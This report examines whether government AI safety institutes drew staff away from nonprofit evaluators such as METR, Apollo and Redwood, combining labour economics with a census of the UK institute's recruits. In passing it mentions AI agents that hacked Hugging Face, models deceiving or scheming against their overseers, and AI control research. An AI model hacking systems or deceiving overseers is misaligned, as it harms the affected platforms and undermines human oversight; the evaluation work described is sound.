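# Whether government AI safety institutes drew staff away from nonprofit evaluation and research groups

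## The institutes, the nonprofits and what the question asks

Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI systems or study their risks. The institutes needed people who could test large AI models for dangerous abilities, and few people had done that work. The British government surveyed the field in November 2023 and found that only a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most testing took place inside the companies that build them. A few nonprofits had also started this work and wanted the same specialists. Some people think governments staffed their institutes by drawing people away from the nonprofits. Others think the institutes brought new people into AI safety, the work of understanding and preventing harm from AI.

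An evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Evaluations have no pass or fail mark under the definition in the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). To learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, testers can ask it for detailed advice on a harmless virus. Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the British institute, explained in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that a model that can give such advice could give it for a dangerous virus too.

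### The government institutes

The UK was first. Its Prime Minister and Technology Secretary announced a taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, and by September they were calling it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November 2023, at the time of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute, and the taskforce's researchers formed the core of the staff. The government also promised to match the taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show a continuing need. That promise probably helped with recruitment, since a nonprofit usually has to go back to its donors much sooner. On 14 February 2025 the body was renamed the AI Security Institute ("the UK institute"). It is part of the science department, has no regulatory powers, and relies on voluntary agreements with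 AI companies to test their models before release. It now has more than 100 technical staff.

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and housed it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In early 2025, by TIME's estimate, the UK institute's budget was around ten times larger than the US institute's. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the US institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the trade publication MeriTalk. An executive order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, and the institute's web page now uses the name *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence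 (CAISSI)*. This report calls it "the US centre" throughout. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The European Commission created the EU AI Office in early 2024. The office implements the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and contains a safety unit. Kore and Dhawan point out in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that this combines technical testing and legal enforcement in one body. Only part of the office's staff therefore does work that resembles a nonprofit evaluator's. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and several other countries also have institutes or equivalent bodies.

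### The outside groups

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. According to METR's posts, the team announced on 19 September 2023 that it would separate, and on 4 December it announced its new name and its future as a standalone nonprofit. Some accounts date its founding to the separation in 2023. METR was setting up on its own in the same months that the British government was hiring for its new institute.

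METR is best known for measuring the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, based on how long they take humans. It gets its money mainly from private philanthropies and accepts free computing credits from the AI companies but no cash, according to a New York Times article that ran in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

Apollo Research, based in London, started in May 2023, according to Luthien, another AI safety organisation. It tests whether models deceive the people who use and oversee them. For its first years it operated as a nonprofit under a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that lends a project its legal and financial status. On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced a spin-off into a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investors' money while committing itself to a stated public purpose. By then it had raised a first investment round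 but had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit entity.

A researcher who left Apollo for the UK institute in 2024 was leaving a nonprofit, but Apollo is now a company. Its growth since January 2026 is also weak evidence about how nonprofits are faring, because it can now hire with investors' money.

Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2021, is strictly speaking a research group rather than an evaluation nonprofit, since it does more research than testing for clients. It mainly studies AI control, or ways to keep an AI system from doing damage even if the system is working against its operators. This work draws on much the same skills as evaluation.

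The work of these groups overlaps with that of the institutes, in places almost completely. The UK institute's founding paper listed, among the things it would test for, the ability to deceive human operators, in which Apollo specialises, and the ability to replicate autonomously, which METR has long worked on. The current research areas of the AI Security Institute, as it is now called, include control, which is Redwood's field, and autonomy, which is METR's. Kore and Dhawan read the 2025 change of name as a turn towards security threats and away from matters such as bias. If they are right, the change left the institute's overlap with these three groups largely intact.

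The institutes and the nonprofits overlap little in other areas. The UK institute also tests whether AI models can help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, and some of that testing needs secret knowledge that only a government holds. METR would probably never have interviewed a weapons specialist who moves to the institute from a defence laboratory.

The groups have also been partners from the start. ARC Evals was among the taskforce's first partners in September 2023, and Redwood Research joined soon afterwards. The UK institute later worked with Redwood on a sketch of a safety case for AI control. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In its founding paper, the UK institute promised to support and complement private evaluators and not to compete with them. That promise was about the work, so the institute could keep it and still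 hire its partners' staff.

### Five terms for what hiring can do

The argument is easier to follow with names for the separate things that can happen when a government institute hires somebody.

- A direct move is a change of job from a nonprofit to a government institute. Ana tests models at a nonprofit, resigns, and starts at the UK institute a month later.
- A diverted entrant never worked at a nonprofit but would have joined one if the government post had not existed. Ben finishes a doctorate and takes a job at the institute; without it, he would have taken Ana's old employer's offer.
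- Refilling is what happens when the nonprofit hires someone else into the place that Ana left, or that Ben never took. Carl gets Ana's job. If Carl came from another nonprofit, though, the gap has only moved along.
- Net addition is the number of people working on AI safety with the institute in existence, minus the number there would have been without it. Dina tests computer security for a bank and would have stayed there; she joins the institute, and the net addition is one. Ana's move, taken alone, adds nobody.
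- Crowding out is government hiring that leaves nonprofits with fewer or less able staff than they would otherwise have had. Ana's employer cannot replace her, or replaces her with Emil, who will need two years to learn what she knew.

Anyone who looks up Ana's career can see her move, but Ben's diversion doesn't show in his record because he went straight from a university to the government. A count of direct moves can therefore be very low even when nonprofits are losing many of the people they would have hired.

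The definition of a direct move also leaves out people who came from AI companies. TIME wrote that the UK institute had "poached" well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and CEPA, a think tank, used the same verb in a 2026 article. Those reports are about companies losing staff, so they are very little evidence about METR or Redwood, although people sometimes take them as evidence that the institute drew staff away from the field as a whole.

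### Two questions that are often run together

Whether nonprofits ended up with fewer or weaker staff than they would otherwise have had is a different question from whether the field as a whole grew. People tend to argue as if answering one settled the other.

An institute can draw staff away from nonprofits and still enlarge the field. Suppose it hires one person from a nonprofit evaluator and four from banks, defence laboratories and software firms who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. If the nonprofit doesn't fill the vacant post, it is one person short even though the field has gained four.

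The answer to both questions can also be no. If an institute recruits only from the safety teams of AI companies and the companies do not replace those people, no nonprofit loses staff and the field stays the same size, with more of its people working for government.

Which question matters more depends on what one wants from nonprofits. Someone who cares only about the total amount of safety work can accept a weaker METR in exchange for a larger field, but this is harder to accept for someone who wants a check on AI companies that is also independent of governments. The UK institute often does not publish its results, as TIME noted, and it has reason to stay on good terms with companies whose cooperation is voluntary.

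Headcounts can also understate the effect of losing one person from organisations this small. In August 2026 METR and Redwood published their investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three people carried it out: two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist. If any one of them had left for a government post, a count of the field would barely have changed, but the investigation might have been much less thorough or might not have happened at all.

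### The two positions

The institutes' earliest recruits suggest that they hired from the same small pool as the nonprofits. In September 2023 the *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report* described a team with experience from DeepMind, Microsoft and three nonprofit or university groups: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to hire, across the bay from METR and Redwood. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* in October 2024 that every part of AI safety was understaffed. If he was right, almost any experienced recruit left a gap somewhere.

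"Experience from" Redwood could mean that someone left a staff job there for the taskforce, or that they had interned there some years earlier. The San Francisco office is also close to most of the large AI companies, and may have hired mainly from them rather than from nonprofits.

The opposing view is that government posts attracted people who would never have joined a nonprofit. These posts offer a line to ministers, access to classified knowledge and the standing of the state, none of which a nonprofit can match. Kore and Dhawan note that institutes cannot match the pay of AI companies and appeal to researchers' wish for public service instead, and that some have tried joint appointments with universities and sabbaticals from industry. Those arrangements could reach people who would not resign from a permanent job to join a small charity. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, wrote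 in a May 2024 progress report of the AI Security Institute that he had found a single AI researcher in the science department in June 2023, and that the institute had over 30 technical researchers within the year. This is good evidence that the state gained capacity, but it does not show where the researchers came from, and nonprofits could in principle have lost every one of them.

The institute's appeal to public service may also win over researchers whom a nonprofit could have hired. Nonprofits, like the institute, pay less than AI companies and recruit people who want to do good.

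The two sides disagree about what the recruits would otherwise have done, and Irving is one of the few who have written about their own case in any detail. He left DeepMind for the UK institute. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he recalls believing at the time that most of the safety research he would have wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company, a view he now thinks was mistaken. It therefore seems unlikely that he would have gone to a nonprofit in 2023 had the institute not existed. That supports the second position on nonprofits' losses, but his move did not enlarge the field, because he already worked on AI safety. He is now leaving to start a nonprofit. His case is a poor guide to what a new graduate would have done, because he is one very senior researcher and both of his essays invite readers to apply to the institute.

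No published study appears to have directly measured whether the institutes drew staff away from nonprofits. It would have to establish, for a world without the institutes, which job each recruit would have taken and whom each nonprofit would have employed. Career histories are often public, but nobody seems to have recorded which offers recruits turned down or systematically asked them where else they would have applied.

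## What economics predicts when government hires from a small pool

When a government hires specialists, the effect on other employers depends mainly on how fast new people become available for the work. If the number of specialists cannot grow, everyone the government hires leaves a gap somewhere else, and other employers have to pay more to keep their staff. If people train for the work or move from neighbouring fields once there are jobs, the government can hire many of them with little harm to other employers.

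### Why supply decides the outcome

The elasticity of labour supply is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do a job rises when its pay rises by 1%. If the elasticity is zero, higher pay attracts nobody new, while if it is 2, a 10% pay rise attracts about 20% more people.

The textbook account starts from a market in which everyone who wants the job at the going pay has one. An institute then opens and adds its own posts. Employers now want more people than there are, so they bid up pay. Higher pay brings new people into the work, and it also makes the existing employers do without some of the staff they would have liked. Pay stops rising once those two effects together have found enough people for the institute. For a small increase in government hiring, the share that adds to the total workforce is

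supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

where the demand elasticity is the percentage by which the other employers cut their staff when pay rises by 1%. The remaining share comes out of those employers.

A nonprofit on a fixed grant has a demand elasticity of about 1, because if pay rises 10%, it can afford roughly 10% fewer people. If all the other employers were in that position, government hiring would add nobody to the workforce at a supply elasticity of zero. At a supply elasticity of 1, the workforce would grow by half the number of government hires, and at 3, by three quarters. There appears to be no estimate of the supply elasticity for AI safety specialists.

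Supply also becomes more elastic over time. In an institute's first months, the number of experienced evaluators is close to fixed whatever the pay, because experience takes years to acquire. Over a few years, software engineers can learn the work and students can choose it. A nonprofit that could not replace a departing researcher in 2023 might therefore have managed it by 2026. An institute mostly adds to the demand for specialists, but a government that wanted to relieve the shortage could pay for training instead. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (Romer 2001) compares these two approaches.

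Two parts of the textbook account fit AI safety badly. It assumes that employers compete through pay, but the institutes recruit largely by offering public service and access to government. Someone may leave a nonprofit for an institute even if neither employer raises pay, so steady pay at nonprofits would not show that they had kept their staff. The account also leaves out people who want to do the work but cannot find a job. If there are more capable people than jobs, an institute can hire those still without one, and no other employer loses staff.

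### Research money that turned into higher pay

Government spending on American science is the closest well-studied case of a state competing for scarce technical staff. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, started from the fact that most research and development spending goes to salaries. If the number of scientists barely responds to pay, a larger research budget mostly raises the pay of existing scientists.

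Goolsbee tested this with wage data from the Current Population Survey, a regular US government household survey. He found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that conventional estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50% too high. For example, if a government raises research spending by 10% and pay rises by 3% as a result, the amount of research done goes up by only about 7%. Treating the full 10% as extra research would overstate the increase by nearly half.

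He also argued that the higher pay hurts employers who get no federal money. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* quotes his example of a computer manufacturer that has to pay its electrical engineers more because the government is paying for electrical engineers elsewhere. METR and Redwood are in a similar position when a government institute opens. According to the same article, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, saw no such gain in pay. This suggests that the harm falls mainly on employers who need nearly the same skills as the government-funded work. In AI safety, those would be groups that test models for autonomy or deception, much more than employers of policy analysts.

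The institutes' effect on pay is probably smaller than the one Goolsbee found for federal research spending. The federal government was paying for a large share of all American research, so it could raise pay across a whole profession. The institutes are small employers compared with the AI companies, which want many of the same people and pay much more. If nonprofits have had to raise salaries since 2023, the companies are the more likely cause.

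Goolsbee's result is also weak evidence about the long run. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, classified all the significant postwar changes in the research budgets of five large US agencies. They found that more money for research outside defence led to more innovation and, in the long run, to higher business productivity, and they estimated the return at 140 to 210%. That makes it hard to believe that the extra money went entirely into pay. It does not contradict Goolsbee, whose largest pay effects were in defence, and Fieldhouse and Mertens did not study where the researchers came from. The postwar period also gave new scientists decades to train, whereas the oldest government institute is three years old.

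### Public jobs and private employment

Economists have done more research on how creating government jobs of any kind affects private employment. In these studies, crowding out means the loss of private jobs to public ones across a whole economy.

The most pessimistic estimate comes from *Public Employment and Labor Market Performances* (Cahuc, Zylberberg and Algan, 2002), which compared 17 rich countries between 1960 and 2000. It estimated that 100 new public jobs eliminated about 150 private ones and raised the number of unemployed people by about 33. IZA World of Labor's *The effects of public sector employment on the economy*, a review of this research, explains that government can destroy more jobs than it creates because its competition for workers pushes up private pay, so firms hire less, and because attractive public jobs lead some unemployed people to hold out for one.

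These figures may exaggerate the damage. Governments sometimes hire because private employment is already falling, and in a comparison across countries the hiring can then appear to have caused the fall. Faggio and Overman (2014), in *The Effect of Public Sector Employment on Local Labour Markets*, made this criticism of the cross-country work and tried to avoid the problem in their own study.

One study covered 352 English local authorities between 2003 and 2007. It predicted the growth in each area's public jobs from the area's starting share of public jobs and the increase in the rest of England, and used that prediction instead of actual growth. This excluded jobs that the government sent to an area because it was struggling, or that appeared there because its population was booming. An extra 100 public jobs were associated with about 50 more jobs in construction and services and about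 40 fewer in manufacturing, with no clear change in the total number of private jobs.

Over the longer period from 1999 to 2007, Faggio and Overman estimated that each extra public job displaced one private job. That estimate is weak because it rests on data that separate public from private jobs less accurately, and because the difference between the two periods was not statistically significant.

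Faggio and Overman suspected that labour supply explained part of their results. The economist Enrico Moretti had found that new manufacturing jobs in American cities led to more jobs in local services. When Faggio and Overman repeated his analysis on English data for 2003 to 2007, new manufacturing jobs were associated with fewer jobs in services and construction. They attributed the difference to a less elastic labour supply in Britain, where strict planning rules may stop people from moving to where the work is, but they could not test that explanation directly.

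These ratios are a poor guide to AI safety. The average area in the English study had about 61,000 jobs, and its public jobs were mostly in fields such as teaching, nursing and local administration. Services gained because public employees spend their wages locally, but nonprofit evaluators do not depend on spending by the institutes' staff, although some take government contracts. Crowding out can also build up slowly in a town, because local pay and house prices take years to rise, whereas among specialists it should be worst at the start and ease as more people train.

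Cahuc and colleagues found that crowding out was significant only where public bodies produced much the same thing as private ones and also offered better pay or working conditions. The institutes and the evaluation nonprofits meet the first condition because both test for autonomy and deception. The second is less clear, since the institutes pay less than AI companies do, but a nonprofit researcher might still find a government post more secure. IZA World of Labor likewise identifies pay-setting as the main influence on crowding out, which is only mild where public pay is close to private pay and adjusts quickly. The institutes' inability to match company salaries therefore protects the companies from losing staff, but it protects nonprofits only if they too pay more than the government.

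In the English results, public hiring did not reduce total private employment between 2003 and 2007, but it did reduce employment in manufacturing. Nonprofits in a growing field could likewise lose staff even as the field's total employment rises. Later research on relocated governments found a similar split. According to What Works Growth's *Public sector relocation rapid evidence review* (2023), each public job that came with the German federal government's move to Bonn in the 1940s removed 0.2 jobs in sectors that sell outside the area and added 1.05 in those that sell locally.

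The English study's estimates were also imprecise. With data on 352 places, Faggio and Overman's margin of error for total private employment ran from a loss of 58 jobs to a gain of 74 for every 100 public jobs. A study of a handful of institutes and nonprofits would have far less data. Even with good records, a statistical comparison would probably not settle whether the institutes weakened the nonprofits, and asking individual recruits about their other offers seems more promising.

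### Who applies when government pays more

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used an experiment to find out which people take government jobs, which the studies of total employment do not show. In 2011 the Mexican government was hiring 350 community development agents to work in poor and often violent municipalities. It advertised in 106 places, and the researchers randomly assigned the pay: 5,000 pesos a month in 65 of them and 3,750 in the other 41. In all, 2,254 people sat a three-hour exam that measured intelligence, personality and motivation for public service. The government then chose by lot which eligible candidates got an offer.

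The better-paid sites drew about 26% more applicants, though that difference could have been due to chance. The applicants there had earned 22% more in their previous jobs and scored higher on the intelligence test. Higher pay also raised the job acceptance rate by 15.1 percentage points from 42.9%, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. With more applicants and a higher acceptance rate, a third more pay produced roughly 70% more recruits, an elasticity of about 2.

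That number describes the supply of workers to one employer, which can be elastic even when the total number of workers is fixed, because that employer can hire from others. An institute may therefore fill its posts easily even when the field has no people to spare.

Only 14% of the applicants in the experiment had a job when they applied, so most could be hired without taking staff from another employer. The share was about 10% at the low-paying sites and about 16% at the high-paying sites, which suggests that higher pay attracted more people who were already employed. An AI institute that recruits people with several years' experience is much more likely to take staff from other employers than a Mexican programme that advertised in community colleges, because almost everyone with such experience has a job.

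Dal Bó and colleagues also found that applicants at the better-paid sites scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about public service motivation, contrary to the common worry that higher pay attracts people who care less about public service. In their model, this happens if motivated people also tend to be the ones other employers value. The result is mild evidence against the hope that institutes and nonprofits attract different kinds of people, with the idealists going to the nonprofits, because a government that improves its offer may attract the same idealists. The evidence is indirect, because the applicants described their own motives and no nonprofit was competing for them in the experiment. J-PAL points out that the experiment also did not test how well the recruits later did their jobs.

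### A worked example

The effect of diverted entrants is easier to see with numbers. All the numbers here are invented.

A hypothetical institute hires 100 people: 15 from nonprofits, 20 from the safety teams of AI companies, and 65 from outside AI safety. Ten of those 65 would have joined a nonprofit if the institute had not existed, so the institute leaves the nonprofits with 25 fewer people. They fill 15 of those places with newcomers who would otherwise have stayed outside the field, and end up 10 short.

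The institute employs 100 people, but the nonprofits are short 10 and the companies have lost 20, so the field gains 70 on net. If the companies also replace their 20 with newcomers, the net gain is 90.

Now change one number. Suppose that 40 of the 65 outsiders, and not 10, would have joined a nonprofit.

| Invented numbers | 10 diverted entrants | 40 diverted entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Hired from nonprofits | 15 | 15 |
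| Hired from company safety teams | 20 | 20 |
| Hired from outside AI safety | 65 | 65 |
| Places nonprofits refill with newcomers | 15 | 15 |
| Nonprofits' shortfall | 10 | 40 |
| Net addition before companies refill | 70 | 40 |

The institute's staff list is the same in both columns, but the nonprofits have 10 fewer people than they would have had without the institute in one case and 40 fewer in the other, so the field's gain differs by 30. Comparing the number of people who left nonprofits with the number who replaced them would miss this loss, because both numbers are 15 in each case. With refilling held steady, the result depends on how many outsiders would otherwise have joined a nonprofit, which staff lists don't show.

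Even the people hired may not know whether they would otherwise have worked at a nonprofit. A new graduate who took the first good offer may never have applied to METR, and can only guess whether METR would have hired them.

### When the person who leaves runs a team

The example counts everyone equally, which understates the effect of losing a senior person. A nonprofit also needs team leaders to hire less experienced people, because someone must have time to supervise them. Surveys of employers, covered in a later section, suggest that people who can lead are in short supply.

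Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three of the 15 people who left nonprofits were team leaders, and that each could have supervised four of the newcomers. If the nonprofits cannot replace the three leaders, they may have to turn those 12 newcomers away and refill only three places instead of 15. In the first column of the table, the nonprofits' shortfall would then rise from 10 to 22, and the field's gain would fall from 70 to 58.

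The leaders may well each run a team of four at the institute, which may be able to hire those four only because the leader came. New people would then learn the work at the institute instead of at the nonprofit. That matters less to someone concerned with the size of the whole field than to someone who wants a strong set of evaluators outside government. If the leader spends the new job briefing officials and supervises nobody, the move matters to both.

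How long such a gap lasts depends on how fast juniors become leaders, which people in the field disagree about. Some think many fairly junior researchers would already make good mentors if given a team, and that organisations learn to supervise by doing it. If so, a nonprofit could promote from within and recover in a year or so. Others think a few people do most of the valuable work and that organisations can't train more of them on demand, in which case the gap could last for years.

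### Whether a new employer costs the others anything

All of this matters less if the field has plenty of good people without jobs. In 2023, the founder of a new AI safety organisation argued that it does, and that this was a reason to start more organisations. The founder was in the middle of a first hiring round and admitted to being biased. The argument applies just as well to a government institute.

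The argument is that far more people are good enough to work on AI safety than there are places for them. The founder guessed 2 to 20 times as many. The low figure counted people who could contribute within about a month of starting, and the high figure those who could do so within six months with decent mentoring. Most people whom existing employers reject cannot contribute at all, because independent research is insecure and suits few of them. Some end up building more capable AI systems instead. A new employer would therefore mostly hire people who would not otherwise have contributed. The value of what they would have done instead, their opportunity cost, is close to zero, so new organisations are worth founding even if more than half of them fail.

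If so, nonprofits in the worked example could refill every place they lost. They would have no shortfall whether the institute had diverted 10 people or 40, and the field would still gain 80, so a long enough queue would make diversion harmless.

Some evidence suggests that government could hire for AI safety without taking staff from nonprofits. Applicants to AI safety jobs at the time reported competing with more than 100 others for a single post, and in some cases more than 500. The founder also noticed that employers in the field could insist on recruits who were useful from the first day, which is possible only with plenty of candidates. Employers in most industries expect to spend months training a new recruit. The founder also knew of people at technology companies who would take a job in AI safety but would not give up a salary to work alone on a grant. A salaried government post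 suits them, and each one who takes it adds to the AI safety workforce unless a nonprofit would have hired them.

The estimate of 2 to 20 is much less reliable. It came from the founder's impressions of the applications and of who had been turned down elsewhere, not from a systematic count. Adding up each organisation's rejections would also make the queue of surplus candidates look much longer than it is, because someone turned down by four organisations and hired by a fifth would be counted four times. The low and high figures differ tenfold because they are based on different standards, and an employer with a stricter standard than the founder's might have found no queue at all.

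The founder considered an objection that also bears directly on government hiring, that a new organisation might tie up talented people who would do more good at a leading AI company. The founder replied that the companies have more money, computing power and prestige, so they can hire away anyone they really want. That seems right about the companies, but a nonprofit like METR cannot count on outbidding a government institute for someone it wants back.

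When it comes to funding, the argument applies better to government institutes than to the new nonprofits it was meant to support. In 2023 several people in the field said that grants were hard to get, and Open Philanthropy, one of its main funders, had only one person working mainly on grants for technical research. A new nonprofit had to compete with existing ones for that person's time and for the same donors' money. A government institute pays its staff out of taxes, so it adds jobs without taking grants from nonprofits, unless donors decide that the government is now dealing with the problem. A nonprofit that loses someone to an institute can also use that person's salary to hire a replacement.

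The argument that new applicants can replace departing staff is weakest for experienced staff. Able applicants who need six months of mentoring can fill junior posts, and an institute that hired mainly from this group in 2023 probably did the nonprofits little harm. But very few people had already run evaluations of the most advanced models. If the institute hired one of them from a nonprofit, the nonprofit could not have replaced that person soon, even with a hundred good applications.

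## Where the UK institute's staff came from

The UK institute is the largest government institute, so if governments drew staff away from nonprofits, the effect should be easiest to see there. It publishes little about who works for it. Its *AISI Team* page listed six leaders and no researchers. Progress reports, appointment notices, press articles and researchers' own profiles together identify 25 of the people who worked for the institute or the taskforce before it, and show where 21 of them came from.

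Five of the 21 people counted came from nonprofits. Only two of those five appear to have left a nonprofit job to join the institute, and neither came from an evaluation nonprofit such as METR. The count is small, though, and covers the institute's leaders much better than its hundred or so technical staff.

### Twenty-one careers

The table sorts people by their last main occupation before joining. Those who came from a degree count under universities, even if they had held a job before it. Those on secondment, who remained employees of the organization that lent them, count under that organization. The table leaves out members of the advisory board because they did not join the taskforce's staff. One of them was Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), METR's former parent.

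| | AI company | University | Nonprofit | Intelligence or civil service | Other | People counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 2 (Irving, Leung) | 3 (Gal, Krueger, Summerfield) | 1 (Chowdhury) | 4 (Beaumont, Burnikell, de Zoete, Ilott) | 1 (Hogarth) | 11 |
| Research staff | 0 | 5 (Davies, Kirk, Pfau, Rajkumar, Souly) | 4 (Hilton, Holmes, Huang, Siddarth) | 0 | 1 (Bloom) | 10 |
| All | 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 21 |

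Four of these people are borderline cases. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, had only a consultative role, according to Computer Weekly. Nitarshan Rajkumar paused a PhD in April 2023 to advise the science department, where he helped hire for the taskforce. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang were on secondment. Excluding these four leaves 17 people, three of whom came from nonprofits.

### The leaders

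All three of the institute's directors came from government. Ollie Ilott, the first, had led the domestic side of the Prime Minister's private office (Frontier AI Taskforce, September 2023). Adam Beaumont, who replaced him in autumn 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. He had worked in government since 2007, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete took over in August 2026 and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

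Trendall (2026) reported in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* that De Zoete's previous post, as an adviser to the science department, was part-time. His government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, also lists him as the Prime Minister's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, when he led the work to set up the institute. Either post puts him in the government column.

Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer since August 2026, has been at the institute since it was a taskforce. He had previously worked on the pandemic and on housing Ukrainian refugees, according to the government biography *Nate Burnikell*. He later led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams. Little in his earlier career suggests he would otherwise have worked on AI safety, so the institute seems to have brought someone new into the field.

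Most of the academics who joined from universities kept their posts or later returned to academic work. Yarin Gal became research director in 2023 and stayed an associate professor at Oxford. Krueger helped the institute for about six months and then returned to academic work and advocacy. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined as a research director in early 2024.

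Two leaders came from safety jobs at AI companies, so their moves took experienced staff from those companies rather than directly from nonprofits. Jade Leung had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks. She joined in October 2023 and had become chief technology officer by the time of the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). In September 2026 the government named her Vice-Chair as she gave up her full-time posts, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving had led the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) recalled that a potential recruit had doubted in July 2023 that the taskforce would ever hire someone like Irving.

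Ian Hogarth himself was a technology investor and entrepreneur. He had backed Anthropic early, and sold his stake after he took the government post.

Among the leaders, only Rumman Chowdhury came from a nonprofit. She was chief executive and co-founder of Humane Intelligence, which studies how AI models harm people in ordinary use. She had also led what the taskforce described as the largest public red-teaming event for generative AI, in which participants tried to make models misbehave. Humane Intelligence is an evaluation nonprofit on a broad definition, although it studies social harm rather than the autonomy or deception that METR and Apollo test for.

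The taskforce announced her recruitment in October 2023, and she apparently kept her job as chief executive. By February 2024, Hogarth wrote, the two sides had agreed to find other ways of working together, partly so that she could concentrate on her other projects. If Humane Intelligence lost any of her time, it was only for a few months, though that would still matter to a small organisation.

### The research staff

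Half of the ten researchers in the table came from universities, mostly as students. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, joined after attending Harvard. Robert Kirk did a doctorate at University College London on how language models and other AI systems perform in situations unlike their training. He finished in January 2025, according to MATS, a nonprofit that trains new AI safety researchers. Jacob Pfau, a research scientist at the institute, is still a doctoral student at New York University, also according to MATS.

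Alexandra Souly is harder to classify. She studied machine learning at University College London, interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and had once been a software engineer at Microsoft, according to MATS's *Alexandra Souly (Alex)*. Classifying her by her last full-time job might put her under Microsoft, but that would be a poor guide to the choice she faced when she joined the institute.

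Four researchers came from nonprofits, but two of them, Siddarth and Huang, were only on loan. They had co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on ways to give the public a say in how people develop and use AI. In 2023 they went to the taskforce on secondment to help develop tests of AI's effects on society. Losing both founders at once could seriously strain an organisation, but people on secondment normally return.

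The other two look like direct moves. Benjamin Hilton, who heads the institute's alignment team, lists 80,000 Hours first among his earlier employers in his profile on an AI safety forum, *Benjamin Hilton*. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Hilton gives no dates, so the order of the list only suggests that he joined the institute straight from there. Holmes writes in *Cameron Holmes* that he was a senior research manager at MATS, where he helped the London team grow, before he became a research manager at the institute.

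Neither man had been testing AI models for METR or Apollo, so their moves did not directly weaken outside evaluation. Holmes's move could still have affected it indirectly, because MATS trains people whom the evaluators might later hire, and a good manager there can help many researchers get started. If MATS could not replace him, the evaluators would later have had fewer trained applicants. Nothing public shows whether this happened.

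Joseph Bloom is in the "other" column because he is hard to classify. In *Joseph Bloom*, he describes himself as a former independent researcher and a co-founder of Decode Research, which builds infrastructure for AI safety research. He does not give Decode's legal form. If it was a nonprofit, his was probably a third direct move from a nonprofit to the institute. Either way, he already worked on AI safety, so his arrival alone did not enlarge the field. He now leads the institute's work on model transparency. This includes finding out whether a model is scheming against the people who oversee it, which is close to Apollo's speciality.

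### Moves from the evaluators and their neighbours

The groups that most plausibly lost people to the institute are METR, ARC, Apollo, Redwood and three related organisations: 80,000 Hours, the AI safety company Conjecture, and GovAI, which researches AI policy. Among the 25 people identified, the only probable direct move from any of these groups is Hilton's, from 80,000 Hours.

Joe Benton may be a second case. He writes on his website that he has worked at Redwood, ARC and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and that he has "spent time with" the taskforce. He doesn't give dates or say which came first, so he may have gone to the taskforce from one of these groups or joined them afterwards. At ARC he worked on a mathematical theory of informal arguments, so even a move straight from there would not have taken anyone from the evaluation team that became METR.

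None of the 25 has a published biography that shows a move from METR, Apollo, Conjecture or GovAI. This is only weak evidence that no such moves took place. A job advert from the AI Security Institute lists Eric Winsor as leading the red team with Davies but does not give his earlier career. MATS's *Cozmin Ududec (Coz)* and *Jacob Merizian* profile the institute's head of Science of Evaluation and the leader of one of its research programmes, but name no previous employer for either. Any of the three could have come from one of these groups. A better test would trace where everyone who has left METR or Apollo since 2023 went, but nobody appears to have published one.

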